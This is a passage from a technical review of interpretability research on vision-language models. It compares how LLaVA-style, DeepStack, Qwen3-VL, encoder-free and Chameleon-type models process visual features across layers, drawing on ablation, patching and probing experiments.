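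Suharitdamrong and colleagues interpret high frequencies as fine details such as edges and texture. That interpretation needs some care because the waves run across patches, not pixels, so a lawn can have a lot of texture within each patch but nearly identical vectors from patch to patch. Neighbouring letters should produce different vectors, which fits the higher values for documents. Some of the difference between the wirings may also come from the image encoder, since each model trained its own copy.

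The researchers then tested whether the models use these differences. They removed frequencies above 90% of the maximum from the visual vectors in one of four groups of layers at a time. Performance fell most in the concatenated models, mainly on text and charts and when the two middle groups were filtered. General knowledge questions were hardly affected. Performance fell much less in the key-value models and almost not at all in the cross-attention models.

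The selective damage is good evidence that concatenated models use differences between neighbouring patches to read text. It is weaker evidence about why the other models read text less well, because the filter affects later layers differently in each design. In a concatenated model, detail removed at one layer is also missing from the next layer's input. In the alternatives, the layers after the filtered group still receive unfiltered features. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because filtering the earliest layers would then have done the most damage. Filtering every layer at once would make the comparison fairer.

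### Whether merging with text states matters

To examine the modality gap, Suharitdamrong and colleagues plotted image and text states along the three directions in which the states varied most. In the concatenated model, image and text states formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged by the final layers. In the other two models, they stayed separate in every layer.

Shukor and Cord found that the gap between image and text never closed in their concatenated models. The two results may differ because states that overlap in three directions can still be far apart in the others. The merging may also have little to do with meaning. Only the concatenated model sends its visual vectors through the feed-forward layers, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment those layers made even noise resemble text. Repeating the plots with random visual tokens would show how much of the merging depends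 on the image.

Comparing attention in the two models gives clearer evidence that their visual vectors differ in usefulness. In the concatenated model, attention from the generated words to the image was mostly in shallow layers on a spatial perception test, but stayed high into the deep layers on a text-reading test. The key-value model had almost the same distribution of attention but scored lower. The amount of attention therefore can't explain the gap, which leaves the contents of the vectors as the explanation.

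A hybrid model with both visual tokens in its sequence and extra keys and values at every layer did best on most benchmarks. Features taken directly from the encoder therefore seem to help even when the sequence also contains visual tokens. But the hybrid processes twice as many visual tokens, which takes a lot of computation.

### DeepStack and the extra features in Qwen3-VL

*DeepStack* (2024) introduced a cheaper way to supply extra features. It concatenates 576 visual tokens as usual, then encodes a version of the image with twice the width and height. This gives four times as many vectors, which the method splits into four groups so that each group contains one vector near every original patch. It adds one group to the visual states after each of the first four layers:

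h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + f_i^l + s_i^l

The new term s_i^l is the added feature. It is zero at text positions and after layer 4.

This raised accuracy on TextVQA from LLaVA-1.5-7B's 58.2% to 62.4%, and the DocVQA score from 28.1 to 39.1, without lengthening the sequence. With a smaller language model, Phi-3, the average over seven tests rose from 49.1 to 51.1. Adding the original tokens again instead of the sharper ones left the average at 49.1, so the benefit came from the new detail. Grouping the vectors without regard to their neighbours gave only 49.0 to 49.3, so the added features apparently have to match the part of the picture that each position already represents.

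In the same experiments, Phi-3 lost little accuracy when all its visual tokens entered before layer 8 of 32 (relative depth 0.25), but its accuracy fell considerably when they entered after the midpoint. This fits the results of Fan and colleagues' similar test of LLaVA-1.5.

Qwen3-VL uses the same mechanism in its first three layers, but with features from three levels of the image encoder, each with its own projector. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* compares versions of an internal 15-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens with and without the extra features. Adding them raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0. The score on OCRBench, which tests reading, rose from 81.0 to 83.6, but accuracy on TextVQA didn't improve.

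Nearly all the tools for LLaVA still work in Qwen3-VL after layer 3. Visual states also remain independent of a later question, because the extra features depend only on the image. In the first three layers, however, a word that becomes readable at a visual position may have come from the extra features. Deng and colleagues' steering experiments that included Qwen3-VL avoid this problem because they edited the last position, where the model injects no features.

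Dictionaries trained on text fit this model worse than they fit a frozen one, because the Qwen team trained the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens of mixed image and text data.

### Which features the answer follows

Patching a visual state after Qwen3-VL has added all its features can't show whether a colour came from the features at the input or from those added later. Du and colleagues separated the two sources by giving each a different version of a picture. They made 128 image pairs from 64 photographs, with one object red in one version and blue in the other. They then supplied the blue object through only one source at a time and asked the model for its colour.

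In the original DeepStack model, changing the later features turned 80 of 128 answers blue, while changing the input turned only 6. But in Qwen3-VL, changing the input turned 81 of 124 answers blue in the 8B model and 93 of 126 in the 32B model, while changing the later features turned none in either. In IBM's Granite Vision, which adds features at seven points, changing the later features had slightly more effect than changing the input. Questions about an unedited object in the same photographs almost never changed their answers, so the edits didn't simply make the models prefer blue.

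For these questions, Qwen3-VL therefore resembles LLaVA in that the decisive information is already present at the input. In DeepStack, a readout at layer 0 would miss the information that usually decides the answer. The models may differ in this way because DeepStack's later features provide a sharper picture, whereas Qwen3-VL's come from earlier stages of the same encoder. But the models also differ in their projectors and training, and Du and colleagues can't separate these causes.

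The later features in Qwen3-VL can affect its answers when the input is poor. With synthetic pictures of stripes, conflicting later features changed 20% of the 32B model's answers when the input was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without a conflict, the model answered every question correctly in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

The later features didn't always repair errors when they gained influence. A stronger blur in both sources lowered the 8B and 32B models' scores by 50 percentage points each. Restoring only the later features recovered 48 points in the 32B model but 8 in the 8B model. On DocVQA, lower resolution had reduced the models' scores by 46 to 52 points, and neither recovered more than 3. The Qwen team did see gains on documents, but those came from training with the extra features, which may have helped the model learn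 without carrying much unique information afterwards.

Du and colleagues also removed one source completely, replacing it with zeros or with its average over 48 images. The table shows percent accuracy on GQA questions about objects' attributes, measured on about 1,000 new images.

| Features at the input | Features added later | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite Vision | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
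| Image | Image | 72.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Image | Zeros | 72.2 | 71.9 | 51.6 | 77.9 |
| Image | Average | 72.0 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 75.7 |
| Zeros | Image | 54.5 | 67.6 | 11.7 | 76.1 |
| Average | Image | 50.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 29.4 |
| Zeros | Zeros | 31.6 | 43.2 | 1.0 | 11.5 |

When features conflicted, DeepStack usually followed the later ones, yet it lost less than two points when those were replaced with zeros. A source can therefore decide an answer without being necessary for it. In the table, replacing the input features with zeros makes them seem essential to Granite Vision and almost unnecessary to DeepStack, but replacing them with averages reverses both conclusions. In any ablation experiment, a large drop can mean that the model handles the replacement badly, even if the lost information was available elsewhere.

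### When the language model has to do the encoding

Researchers can use the same tools on encoder-free models as on LLaVA, but the early layers of these models have to do CLIP's work.

In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) measured this with 40 images for each of 31 concepts. At every layer, they averaged each image's visual states and trained a linear classifier to identify the concept from that average. Random guessing would be correct 3% of the time.

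| Model | How the image enters | Accuracy at the input | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Projected pixel patches | 8.4% | 95.5%, at layer 21 of 48 (0.44) |
| EVE | Projected pixel patches | 23.5% | 92.6%, at layer 23 |
| Fuyu | Projected pixel patches | 9.7% | 91.3%, at layer 32 |

Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, already reached 94.2% at the input. The late rise in the encoder-free models therefore reflects visual processing that LLaVA and Qwen3-VL do in their encoders, before the language model.

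CKA supports this interpretation when each row of X represents a whole image and Y comes from DINOv2. The first layers of Gemma 4 12B, EVE and Fuyu most resembled layers 0 to 2 of DINOv2, and deeper layers resembled later ones. The input to Qwen3-VL already matched DINOv2's layer 19 best. Blurring the images also changed Gemma's states most in the earliest layers. CKA between the normal and blurred versions was 0.48 at layer 1 and 0.73 at layer 48, so the early layers depend more on fine detail.

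Ogata and Nakashima tested how long Gemma needs its visual states by adding strong noise to all of them after one layer at a time, then asking whether the thing in the picture was alive. Noise at any layer up to about 23 (0.48) reduced accuracy to the level of always giving the more common answer, while noise at later layers had no effect. The boundary was the same at three noise levels, the largest four times the smallest, so weak noise in later layers probably doesn't explain it.

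The boundary is at about the same relative depth where much of the image-to-text transfer happens in LLaVA, so a transfer near the middle doesn't require a separate encoder. But deciding whether something is alive is an easy yes-or-no task, and the earlier deletion experiments suggest that a model would need the visual states for more layers to write captions or read small print.

Ogata and Nakashima also report that Gemma's visual states align with its language states only temporarily, near this boundary. In the concatenated 0.5B model, image and text states instead merged in the final layers. Temporary alignment would fit a model that uses visual states in its middle layers and little afterward. But the two studies used different measures, and testing both models with the same one would show whether the difference is real.

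Harwath and colleagues tested whether the early layers of Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small need to process image and text together. When they ran the two separately through those layers, accuracy on multimodal reasoning tasks was the same as when the models processed them jointly from the first layer. The early layers therefore don't need to link the image to language for these tasks, although the architecture allows them to.

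Encoder-free models would also make Neo and colleagues' object replacements easier to interpret. Replacing an object's patches at the input of Gemma 4 12B would remove only those pixels, so any remaining evidence of the object would have to come from the rest of the picture.

### Models trained on images from the start

Chameleon and Emu3 generate images as well as text. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) explains that, unlike LLaVA, both turn an image into discrete codes and train from scratch on one sequence of codes and words. Their loss covers image and text tokens.

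Chameleon is trained to predict the next image code at each visual position, and LLaVA is not. Applying the unembedding at these positions therefore matches how Chameleon was trained, which removes one of the main reasons for caution about the logit lens. The results may be less useful for finding concepts, however, because a late state over a dog could represent the code for the next patch of fur instead of the word "dog".

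Ogata and Nakashima found that concepts in Chameleon were hard to decode at the input, easiest to decode at layer 8, and harder again after that. Predicting image codes might explain the decline, since the exact next code depends on both local appearance and the kind of object. Training the same model with and without the loss on image tokens would test this.

Other recent models learn from images early in training but generate only text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a growing shift towards this approach, citing Llama 4, Gemini and K2.5. It argues that attaching an image encoder to a finished language model forces visual information into an existing language space, whereas training on images early lets visual and language representations develop together.

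Training a model on images early doesn't require different wiring, so attention knockout, patching and the logit lens can still work. But without a text-only original, researchers can't test, as Venhoff and colleagues did with Gemma 2, whether visual states match features that existed before the model learned from images. They can still compare visual states with the same model's text states, but image training could have produced a match by shaping both.
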